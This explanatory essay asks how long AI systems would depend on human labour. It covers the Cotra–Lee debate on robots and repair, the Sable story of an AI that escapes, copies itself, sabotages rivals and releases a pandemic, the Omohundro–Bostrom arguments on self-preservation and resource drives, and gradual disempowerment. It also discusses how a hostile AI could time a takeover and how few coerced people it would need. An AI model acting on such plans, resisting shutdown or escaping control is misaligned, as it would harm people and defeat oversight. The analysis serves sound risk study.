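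Over many doublings, the machines would also need new science. Cotra expects them to run short of one material or energy source after another and need a substitute each time. They might have to cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, and with geomagnetic storms, disturbances from the Sun that can damage power grids. Her definition is therefore stricter than an extinction scenario requires. Machines that could survive for ten years on existing chips might kill everyone and use those years to learn how to make more, though this would be a serious risk.

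### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. She expects that if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, the machines could probably carry on for centuries.

In 2026 the magazine *Asterisk* published *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*. Lee put the chance that AI will stop needing people within 20 years at under 10 per cent. His median was 50 years, and he gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it will never happen. Those figures leave at least 40 per cent for 20 to 50 years from now, and 30 to 40 per cent for later.

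Lee based his forecast mainly on how slowly earlier robots have spread. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that travel at four miles an hour, were bringing people lunch. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere, and he couldn't identify any missing invention that explained the delay. He suspects that maintenance costs too much for a business with thin margins. Even after somebody builds a humanoid prototype with all the abilities of a person, he expects making 100 million to a billion affordable, easily repaired copies to take another 10 to 20 years.

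Cotra expects companies to automate physical work and software at the same time, while AI systems become much more intelligent. Where her recent predictions have been wrong, they have been too cautious. In March 2026 she published "I underestimated AI capabilities (again)", which Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* (2026) describes as a report on predictions she had made only that January. This record is some reason to expect software automation to come early, but it is much weaker evidence about motors, mines and factories, where Lee's examples come from.

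### Robot hands

Most humanoids do little useful work. Cotra suspects the main reason is their software, which also held back self-driving cars. If she is right, better software could make today's humanoids useful, and factories already produce them by the thousand. Lee thinks their bodies are inadequate too, especially the hands.

A human hand has 27 bones, more than 30 muscles and, according to Fortune (2026), about 17,000 receptors for light touch, which are densest towards the fingertips. Lee said that dancing is fairly easy for a robot because the physics is simple, whereas picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right amount of force. Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot-vacuum company iRobot and the best-known sceptic, argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that the hundreds of millions of dollars or more now going into training humanoid robots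 will not make them dexterous. Clara Collier, who chaired the debate, took part of his argument to be that nobody yet has the sensors to record what a skilled hand feels, so robots have nothing suitable to learn from.

She also gave the usual reply that a robot need not copy human senses. Self-driving cars make up for poor cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and a robot hand might similarly combine pressure sensors with infrared. Touch sensors are improving. Asian Robotics Review's *Impatient for Results?* describes a hand from the Singapore company Sharpa with more than 1,000 sensors in each fingertip, which can detect a force equal to the weight of half a gram. Sharpa admits that such hands still have limits, and Brooks expects robot hands to lag behind human ones for at least another decade, until about 2036 or later. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI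 will probably already exist by about 2036.

Robots have problems with strength and wear as well as touch. Tesla paused production of its Optimus robot in mid-2025 because the robot's joint motors overheated, its transmissions wore out quickly and its hands were weak, according to Sify, a technology site. In the redesigned hand, 25 motors in the forearm pull on the fingers through tendons, much as human muscles do.

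Cotra wanted to know whether anyone could build an excellent robotic hand for $100 million. If so, the remaining problem would be cost, which usually falls as production grows. But the starting price matters a lot. Solar panels have become roughly 20 per cent cheaper each time total production has doubled. At that rate, the price of a hand would fall from $100 million to $10,000 after about 41 doublings, or more than two trillion hands. Starting from $100,000, it would take only about ten doublings. Prices could fall faster than this, because much of the price of a first prototype is design work that doesn't have to be repeated. Brooks is more pessimistic. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes him as saying that machines that move real loads might become only about four times cheaper, because they can't shrink as electronics have.

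Lee conceded that cheap, reliable humanoids with poor hands could still do most tasks, though the world's machines might first need to be redesigned with bigger knobs. In that case, poor hands would delay self-sufficiency by the time needed to refit the factories, but wouldn't prevent it.

### Wear and repair

Lee is more concerned about durability. He described a robot that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs repairs after a few days. With food and rest, a human body can work for decades in a wide range of conditions and heal small injuries, such as a cut finger, on its own.

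The number of robots that factories must make each year just to replace worn-out ones is

replacements a year = number of robots ÷ working life in years

A billion robots that lasted ten years each would need 100 million replacements a year, a little more than the number of cars the world makes. If they lasted one year, they would need a billion, and if an elbow motor wore out after a week and the owner scrapped the whole robot, they would need 52 billion.

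Repairing a robot takes far less work than replacing it, provided that robots can do the repairs. Suppose each robot breaks down once a week and another robot spends eight hours fixing it. Each breakdown then takes up 16 hours of robot time, out of the 168 hours that a robot could work in a week, so repairs use about 10 per cent of the workforce's time. A machine economy could sustain that loss if it had the parts. In a competitive market, though, companies would choose a person or a simpler machine over such a robot, so Lee doubts that they will buy enough of these robots for the technology to mature.

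Cotra asked whether Lee would extrapolate from a clear trend, such as production of fully capable robots doubling every year. Lee agreed that manufacturing growth is quite predictable once it starts, but he didn't think improvements in reliability were. Ten years ago Waymo's software handled 99 per cent of situations correctly, and it proved very hard to predict how long the company would need to reach 99.99 per cent. Brooks also uses Waymo as an example, and writes that getting a product to work at scale is "orders of magnitude harder" than satisfying the first few dozen customers.

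### The jobs that are left

Lee expects companies to automate most of a job and hire a person for the rest. A robot bolted to the factory floor is cheaper and tougher than a humanoid and can do 90 per cent of a task if a worker sets a box of parts beside it. He thinks machines could eventually do 95 to 99 per cent of most jobs and still need people everywhere, because the remaining work is scattered. Somebody has to climb telephone poles, crawl under buildings to connect cables, and be at a particular mine in Chile when a machine there jams.

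The world has about 3.6 billion workers. If machines did a given share of all their work and people did the rest, the number of people still needed would be:

| Share of work that machines do | People still needed |
|---|---|
| 99% | 36 million |
| 99.9% | 3.6 million |
| 99.99% | 360,000 |
| 99.999% | 36,000 |
| 99.9999% | 3,600 |

These figures are too high in one respect, because a machine economy would need no schools, restaurants or hospitals, and few farms. They are also too low in another, because one person can't do one per cent of a job in Chile and one per cent of another in Norway. Suppose the machines relied on 50,000 mines, factories and power stations, and each needed one person on hand at all hours. A week has 168 hours, so covering one post with people who work 40 hours a week takes 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 people. The machines would therefore need about 210,000 people, even if most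 of them had little to do.

Cotra guessed that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and Lee agreed, though neither had a count to rely on. They disagreed about how small the number could become before it reached zero. Cotra found it plausible that an AI civilisation with millions of robots might need only thousands of people, for odd jobs like those that remain in almost fully automated factories. Lee did not, and thought the total might be in the millions, or the tens or hundreds of millions.

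Lee accepted that people might lose their authority long before they stopped being useful. In principle, an AI system could make all of a society's important decisions while people wore cameras and earpieces and followed its instructions. Lee thought this would become possible a decade or more before robots could do everything cost-effectively, although he hoped people wouldn't put up with it. He estimated that such a society would need tens of millions of people.

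The number of workers that machines still need determines how much human cooperation a hostile AI system would require. Tens of millions of workers in many countries can strike or sabotage equipment, and somebody has to feed and house them. Cotra pointed out that if the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors might be enough. Nearly everyone else could then die without endangering the machines. The 820,000 survivors of Vermeer's hypothetical disease would be more than enough to fill 210,000 posts, but only if enough of them had the necessary skills and were where the work was.

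Cotra also expects a confusing period in which robots do most of the work, people still do odd jobs, and nobody is sure whether the machines could manage alone. An AI system might be unsure too, and if it attacked people too early, it could kill a few technicians whose knowledge it turned out to need.

### Know-how that nobody wrote down

Lee illustrated this danger by imagining that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thought the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the chip factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know details such as the settings that prevent a fault in one machine. This is *tacit knowledge*, know-how that workers use but that is not written down.

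Cotra answered that companies could train AI systems on this work before the workers disappeared, because automating it would be profitable. Cotra's other answer was that AI systems might become so good at learning that they could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve through trial and error.

Sarah Constantin, who writes about science and technology, doubts in *Rethinking AI* that papers, manuals and diagrams contain enough for an AI system to invent something that works on the first try. She also admits that she was wrong to think AI-trained industrial robots weren't going to happen. Cotra's claim is weaker than the one Constantin doubts, because it allows the machines to fail at first, but repeated attempts take time. If a batch of chips takes three months and each attempt depends on the result of the one before, twelve attempts take three years. At the failure rate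 in Meta's cluster, about a quarter of the machines' existing GPUs would have stopped working by then. The machines could survive three years of such losses, but not the decades that Lee imagines.

His thought experiment also gives the machines a harder task than a planned takeover would, because the workers vanish without warning. An AI system that chose when to act could first spend years collecting the workers' knowledge, for example from cameras and machine records in the factories it helped to run. The need for tacit knowledge would then lengthen the preparation but not the takeover itself.

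Whether companies will collect that knowledge anyway depends on how profitable it would be. Collier thought companies had a much stronger incentive to automate a chip factory than to deliver lunches. Lee wondered whether a factory without people would run much faster or only save on salaries. He guessed that chip makers had already automated most routine tasks and mainly needed people to fix machines. Cotra replied that AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced ones, can supply. Anything that allowed more factories to open, including in countries short of trained workers, would therefore be very valuable.

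Collier saw a weakness further up the supply chain, where many suppliers make obscure parts that nobody has much reason to train a specialised AI to produce. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to fill these gaps. She compared them with language models, which learned to write essays, code and answer history questions at around the same time because their training covered so much. The comparison is less convincing because robots have nothing like the internet's stock of text to learn from, and somebody has to record most physical skills from scratch.

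### Machines that need no robots

All these obstacles apply only if the machines use robots and chips much like today's. Cotra thinks they might skip that stage if a superintelligence in a data centre directed people and robots in a laboratory to make tiny, partly biological machines that can copy themselves. She finds it hard to give this route a very low probability. She and Lee disagree about how quickly systems far more intelligent than people could invent such a technology.

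Lee compared the problem with building a bird. Aeroplanes outperform birds in several ways, but nobody can build a machine that lands on a branch and uses as little energy as a bird does. Human bodies may have similar advantages over steel and plastic, and a technology that matched them might take decades to develop. He doubted it would take for ever, because enough intelligent AI systems would probably find a way. Microscopic replicators would make robot hands, scattered jobs and most of the know-how in chip factories irrelevant, so slow progress in robotics can't rule out an early date. However, Drexler's critics have questioned whether such replicators are feasible.

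### Sable, a machine that waits

Yudkowsky and Soares include both routes in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Its middle section is a story about Sable, an AI model that keeps most people alive until it can replace them. The dates below come from SuperSummary's study guide to the book.

| Time | What happens in the story |
|---|---|
| One night | The company Galvanic runs Sable for 16 hours on difficult mathematics, and Sable plans its escape |
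| Days later | Galvanic releases it to business customers, and Sable steals a copy of itself |
| The next two months | Sable quietly gathers money, human helpers and a few robots |
| Three months after that | Sable sabotages rival AI projects, and soon afterwards causes a pandemic |
| Six months after the outbreak | A tenth of humanity has died |
| A year later | The disease returns, and robots begin to replace dead workers |
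| Three years after Sable left the laboratory | Sable learns to improve itself safely and becomes a superintelligence |
| About a week later | It has the tools for self-copying microscopic machines |

The book contrasts Sable's speed of thought with the slowness of everything else. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes for a video version, quotes the book's figures. Sable runs on 200,000 GPUs and thinks 100 vectors (long lists of numbers) a second on each, so in 16 hours it thinks

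200,000 × 100 × 57,600 seconds ≈ 1.2 trillion vectors

A person would need about 14,000 years to think all of Sable's vectors, if each were worth one word. Sable still takes three years to stop needing people, because building robots and factories and changing politics take time however fast it thinks.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a fictional AI called Sable could release a disease that kills everyone at once. Scott Alexander's review in Astral Codex Ten explains that Sable holds back because it still needs people to keep the power on and maintain the data centres. Instead, it releases a disease that seems like a mild cold but causes cancer about a month later. Each patient needs a custom cure, and only Sable's public version can design them fast enough. People devote every GPU in the world to the work, and Sable in effect chooses whom to save. The deaths also leave too few workers,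 which ends resistance to automation.

Sable also waits because, if it made itself more intelligent before it understood its own workings, its successor might have different goals. Once it has solved that problem, it needs people only until it has enough robots or has invented microscopic machines, whichever comes first. It may then kill the survivors deliberately, or they may die from the effects of its industry, whose waste heat boils the oceans. The preparation time is about three years. The book doesn't give the execution time, but it is presumably short because the microscopic factories can double as often as once an hour.

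Three years would be very fast if Sable had to rely on robots. A tenth of the world's workers is 360 million people, and replacing them would take 90 million robots if each did the work of four people. That is about ten doublings from the 80,000 or so robots that factories may have made by the end of 2026. The story leaves roughly 31 months between the outbreak and Sable's breakthrough, so the number of robots would have to double every three months, about twice as fast as American tank production at its wartime peak. Sable would need fewer robots if the economy shrank after so many deaths. Even so, Sable stops depending on people mainly because of the breakthrough.

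Yudkowsky and Soares don't regard three years as their best estimate. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* calls the story an "especially slow and comprehensible scenario" among the plausible ones. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the plot could then have jumped from the mathematics test almost straight to superintelligence. In that version, people might be needed for only a few weeks. The website's index of questions about the story describes the ending as Yudkowsky and Soares's best guess at what is physically possible.

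Alexander found the plot needlessly dramatic. Sable becomes dangerous because of a new technique that makes it more intelligent the more chips it uses at once, and he thought this assumption needed more defence. He also thought Sable didn't need to scheme so hard to get its factories, because investors would compete to build them. If he is right about the investors, AI systems could become self-sufficient without a pandemic, but people would have more time to notice that something was wrong. The video version partly answers his first objection by replacing the technique with many separate copies of a model more like today's.

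In a review for Lawfare, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) went further. He argued that people could stop Sable at each obstacle it overcomes in the story, for example by protecting the model file better or by using other AI systems to monitor it. He also thought that microscopic self-copying factories might be hard to invent, particularly for a system only moderately more intelligent than people. And he found it implausible that nobody in the story suspects an AI system during years of plague. The computer failures of November 2026 support him on this, because many people wrongly suspected that hostile AI had caused them. However, frequent false alarms might make a real attack easier to dismiss.

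### Evidence that would favour Cotra or Lee

Disputes of this kind are at least partly open to evidence. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used AI models to analyse arguments about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. It found that guests who disagreed about extinction differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect, and rarely disagreed about present facts. Cotra and Lee partly fit this pattern, but they also disagree about a present fact: whether today's humanoid bodies are good enough for better software to make them useful.

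That question may have an answer within a few years. Cotra would like to see graphs of how fast robot hands are improving and how many humanoids factories make. She would push back her forecast for the robot route if general-purpose robots, such as those Google DeepMind has demonstrated, stopped improving. Lee is watching how many humanoids there are, what they can do, what they cost and how easy they are to repair. A rapid rise in their number, even if they were mediocre, would persuade him he was wrong.

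Production of humanoid robots was doubling every six months up to 2025, but Goldman Sachs expects the market to grow from 20,000 robots that year to only 1.4 million in 2035, according to Fortune (2026). That is a doubling about every 20 months. The forecast reflects what the bank thinks customers will buy, so it is weak evidence about what machines will be able to do. If it proved correct, though, there would be far too few humanoids in 2035 to run the world's mines and factories, and Cotra's ten-year forecast would depend on specialised machines or the microscopic route.

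Lee and Cotra would interpret some evidence differently. If specialised machines spread quickly but humanoids remained rare, Lee would conclude that people were still essential. Cotra would count any automation of chip factories, mines and power stations as progress towards self-sufficiency, although she accepted that the last few jobs might need humanoids or something stranger.

The most useful figure would be the number of people that AI systems depend on, measured every year. Cotra wants researchers to record what people and robots do at each step of the whole chain, starting with how automated TSMC already is. If she is right, the number should keep falling through the millions and into the thousands. If Lee is right, it should fall quickly while machines take over the routine work, then level off with millions of people still doing the last one per cent. An AI system secretly preparing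 to outlast people would also have to reduce this number, so Cotra suggests watching for AI systems that try to reduce their dependence on human help.

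## Displacement without any wish to harm

The number of people needed to keep machines running could also fall to zero without any AI system planning it. Companies that automate their mines and factories to save money would have the same effect as an AI system that did so to outlast people. Without a hostile act, the pace of displacement depends on how quickly people hand over work, money and authority.

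### Four motives

Scenarios usually give machines one of four motives. The robots of *R.U.R.* act out of anger. A more calculating machine might act to protect itself, since people can switch it off, or to get the land, energy and materials that people use. An indifferent machine would harm people only through doing something else. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Soares heads, expects a misaligned superintelligence to wipe out humanity "either directly or as a side-effect of other operations", according to *The Stories We Govern By* (2025).

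A machine's motive would affect how quickly it displaced people. A machine that hated people would search for the last survivors, so it would meet the RAND team's requirement that the machine aim for extinction. A machine protecting itself would have to act while people could still switch it off, but could leave them alone afterwards. One that wanted resources, like Consensus-1 in *AI 2027*, would take land as fast as its industry grew. An indifferent machine would have no reason to hurry or to hunt anyone, but also no reason to stop when people began to die.

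### Why different goals could have the same result

The main argument for expecting harm without hatred is that survival and resources would help a machine achieve almost any goal. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2007) called tendencies to seek these "drives" and expected them in any sufficiently advanced system unless its designers explicitly counteracted them.

*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play chess if somebody turns it off, so it tries to prevent that. Extra computers would help it, so it breaks into other machines and copies itself. It also seeks more space, time, energy and matter, and its goal doesn't include avoiding harm to whoever has them now. It also tries to keep its goal from being changed. A system that loves books, for example, would resist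 any change that made it want to burn them, because its future self would then work against what it values now.

Bostrom (2012) divides the argument into two claims in *The Superintelligent Will*. The *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end, so a brilliant system could care only about calculating the digits of pi. The *instrumental convergence thesis* is that some intermediate aims help with a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent systems would pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He dislikes calling these aims "drives" because an aim can be useful without being felt as an urge, as filing a tax return is for most people.

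Even a modest goal might not limit the resources a system takes. Bostrom imagines a system whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use spare resources to check the count repeatedly. If it starts with an estimated one-in-a-thousand chance that the count is wrong, and each check halves that chance, twenty checks reduce it to about one in a billion. A twenty-first check would achieve almost nothing, but the system will still run it if no other action serves its goal better and the check uses up nothing that matters to that goal. A designer could therefore stop the checking early by attaching even a small penalty to each check, provided that the system really adopted the penalty as part of its goal.

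Bostrom's argument applies most strongly to a system that has no serious rivals and has the technology to gather resources while using very few. Without that technology, expansion may use more resources than it brings in, and competitors may already have taken everything before a latecomer arrives. He also says that the argument predicts a system's intermediate aims but not its specific actions. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect displacement eventually, but no estimate of how long it would take.

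### Objections to the argument

Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, examined four possible problems with the theory. One is that some goals undermine themselves, such as an intelligent system's urgent desire to be stupid, which Bostrom had already accepted as an exception. Another, raised by the physicist Max Tegmark, is that a goal stated in everyday terms may stop making sense once a system understands the underlying physics.

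The objection from moral realism is that if there are moral facts, and anyone who fully understands them wants to act on them, then a sufficiently intelligent machine would not stay indifferent to people. Bostrom answers that a system could plan superbly and still lack whatever ability is needed to grasp moral facts. Nobody can test this yet, and it would be rash to rely on a machine becoming kind on its own.

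Häggström's remaining challenge is that people are intelligent but rarely pursue one fixed goal, and they often let their goals change. Omohundro expected self-improving machines to become more consistent, because inconsistency wastes resources. For example, a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will keep buying tickets and end up back where they started. But Bostrom points out that an agent which doesn't expect anyone to exploit its inconsistencies may lose little by keeping them. Machines might therefore stay as inconsistent as people are. That would be only partly reassuring, because people, despite their inconsistency, have turned almost half of the world's habitable land over to farming and driven many animal species extinct without hating them.

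Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. On one common view, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but whether it does can depend on what the action is compared with. Seizing a power station might help a chess robot more than doing nothing but less than spending the same week studying openings. The robot would then have no reason to seize it. The argument shows that a machine would take people's resources only if taking them serves the machine's goal better than the alternatives, including buying them.

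### An extinction that nobody planned

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) use stories to answer people who ask how AI could kill everyone. They define "omnicide" as an event that kills all or almost all humans, and sort such events by who, if anyone, intends to kill. They put an event that fits several categories in the first of those listed in their table.

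| Who intends to kill | How the story ends | Time given for the deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Machines take over the farmland and people starve | A few years after farming stops |
| States | Automated drone defences escalate into a world war | None |
| Institutions | A robotics company fighting governments releases a disease | Months |
| Individuals | Small groups attack after rehearsing in simulated worlds | None |
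| AI systems | AI rulers turn living things, including people, into materials and fuel | None |

The story in which nobody intends to kill begins with office work.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2026 | Many industries use language models for business correspondence |
| From 2027 | Humanoid robots become common, at perhaps 2 per cent of the human-shaped figures in big cities |
| 2028 or 2029 | People widely debate whether robots deserve moral rights |
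| 2030 | Robots join the workforce as legal persons and quickly take over almost all paid work |
| No date | Robots outnumber people as consumers and voters, and solar panels and other infrastructure replace farms |
| Within a few years of the end of farming | Most remaining people die of hunger or other side effects |

Displacement takes roughly five years from the first step. The time to extinction is unknown because Critch and Tsimerman don't say when farming ends.

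The early dates leave too little time to build enough robots. About 1.7 billion people live in cities of more than a million, so robots equal to 2 per cent of that population would number about 34 million. Reaching that total from 80,000 at the end of 2026 would take 8.7 doublings. If the number doubled every six months, it would reach 34 million in spring 2031, after robots take over the workforce in the story.

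The step from unemployment to hunger depends on the price of land. American solar developers often pay several times what a farmer would to rent the same field, but farms survive because solar companies need only a small part of the land. If machines needed much more of it, food would become scarce and its price would rise. Farmers could then outbid the solar companies as long as people had money for food. People in the story starve because they have no wages, own almost nothing and can't outvote the robots. If only humans could vote, they could tax the machines to buy food, so granting robots political rights is probably the most important step in the story.

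Displacement could also be much faster at the end than at the beginning. The world has about 16 million square kilometres of cropland and makes roughly 3,000 square kilometres of solar panels a year. If production doubled every year from the end of 2030 and all the panels went on cropland, they would cover it in late 2042. Seven years earlier, they would cover less than 1 per cent, and half the cropland would be lost in the final year. Machines would have good reason to start with deserts, which are sunnier and cheaper, and that would delay the loss of farmland.

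The claim that nobody means to kill is also strained. Some people in the story protest violently, and the machines kill them "as pests". By Critch and Tsimerman's own rule, an omnicide is intentional if nearly everyone dies as a result of an intent to kill some people. Critch and Tsimerman can reply that most people die of hunger, not in the fighting. But if the protesters might have saved the farms, killing them helped cause the famine.

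Their taxonomy leaves out extinction through falling birth rates, because nobody is killed and the process is slower. If each generation were half the size of the last and generations were 30 years apart, the population would fall from eight billion to one after 33 generations, or about a thousand years. This is the slowest of the peaceful routes and would leave the most time to change course.

### When institutions stop needing people

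*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) argues that AI could cause extinction without ever reaching human-level intelligence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how people might lose control even if no AI system tries to take it. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't work without human labour. AI could remove the need for that labour and so weaken people's ability to steer them.

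In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers. Companies make coffee for ordinary people because they earn money to spend on it. If AI did the work, that money would go elsewhere, and companies would serve whoever received it. Firms that insisted on human managers would lose out to competitors that didn't.

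Governments depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. States that live on oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens, and can often ignore them more easily. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and had automated police would need its citizens even less. Norway, a healthy democracy with a great deal of oil, is a partial counterexample, but it was a democracy before it found the oil, and people still staff its ministries, courts and army.

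Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an idea that ruined the communities holding it tended to die out with them. If AI systems produced and passed on most ideas, an idea could keep spreading even if it ruined the people who held it.

The obvious remedies move the problem from one institution to another. A state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then rely on a state that no longer needed them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence elections and public opinion.

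Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than today but have a shrinking share of wealth and influence. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to get food, land and energy even though the economy is thriving. Relative disempowerment is enough for displacement, but only absolute disempowerment threatens extinction. The paper's case for relative disempowerment is much stronger. One of its examples is England's landowners, who lost power to industrialists. That shift took roughly a century, and the landowners mostly remained comfortable because the new economy still needed people and still sold them food.

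The paper gives no timescale of its own. It includes a simplified model in which wages rise at first and collapse shortly before machines can do everything, so people might feel prosperous until quite late. Its only dates for extinction come from a 2024 forecast by Critch, which it quotes. He saw a 50 per cent chance, in addition to other dangers from AI, that people would gradually cede control of the Earth and die out as a result. He placed most of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last survivors dying between 2040 and 2050. Based on the midpoints of those periods, extinction would follow about ten years after people lost control. The forecast is one researcher's judgement, and he didn't calculate it from the growth of any industry.

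### Whether people would resist

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that such accounts leave out how societies push back. He accepts that they include feedback, but says all of it makes the danger worse. In his view, they describe people sliding into catastrophe "without meaningful opposition", which would be historically unusual.

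English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters won limits on the use of AI after their strike in 2023. Jedlička notes that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. He also expects countries to diverge, since the European Union protects workers more than the United States does and China's government controls its companies more tightly. He uses "social singularity" for the point when people's anticipation of very powerful AI redirects its development, possibly before anyone has built it.

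The accounts do contain a mechanism, which *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws as a flowchart: AI becomes capable, employers adopt it widely, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford what they need to live. The paper also identifies places to intervene, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

Kulveit and colleagues also consider resistance. They propose regulation, taxes on AI revenue and cultural norms against handing over too much. They expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps, because countries that reject them will grow faster. This answers the part of the criticism that concerns laws. They say less about strikes and revolts, and mainly assume that surveillance and automated forces would defeat them.

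That assumption depends on when people revolt. The Luddites, as the textile workers called themselves, faced thousands of human soldiers, who could in principle have refused to fight. A revolt could succeed while machines still needed tens of millions of workers, but would probably fail once machines had taken over repairs and policing. People would therefore have to resist early, when their pay is still rising in the simplified wage model.

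Jedlička's criticism makes a smooth decline less likely, but it doesn't show that displacement would take longer. Conflict could speed up displacement if governments fighting rebels or one another automated their armies sooner. He accepts that his mechanisms might take "years or decades" to take effect, and that events could follow the gradual accounts for a long time before a sudden revolt.

### Whether machines would keep people

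The biophysicist Gregory Stock thinks a superintelligence would have little reason to get rid of humans. In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, an extract from his 2026 book, he points out that people already work long hours to build data centres, power stations and chip factories, and hand over control of more and more systems, so they already do almost everything a machine could want from servants. He also argues that machines would prefer space, which is dry, cold and practically endless, to a wet planet.

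The argument about servants holds for as long as machines need human servants, which Cotra thinks may be less than ten years and Lee thinks could be fifty. After that, people would have to compete with robots. A person runs on about 100 watts of food energy, a tenth of what a robot might use, but crops capture so little sunlight that each person needs about 2,000 square metres of cropland. At 10 watts per square metre, a solar farm on the same land would produce 20 kilowatts, enough for 20 robots. If each robot did the work of four people, the land that feeds one servant could power robots doing the work of 80. Bostrom had warned that a system that cooperates with people only because they are useful will stop when something else serves its goal better.

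The argument that machines could use resources in space instead is stronger. The Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so machines that could collect the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving the planet to people. But they would have to build the rockets and factories on Earth first, and would need its metal and energy most during those years. An indifferent system might also take the Earth's tiny share because its goals gave it no reason not to.

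Stock also describes what a hostile superintelligence would do, although he doesn't expect one. It would serve people for 100 years while they came to rely on it for transport, food, power and medicine, then switch itself off everywhere at once. The death toll would depend on how many people still knew how to farm without it.
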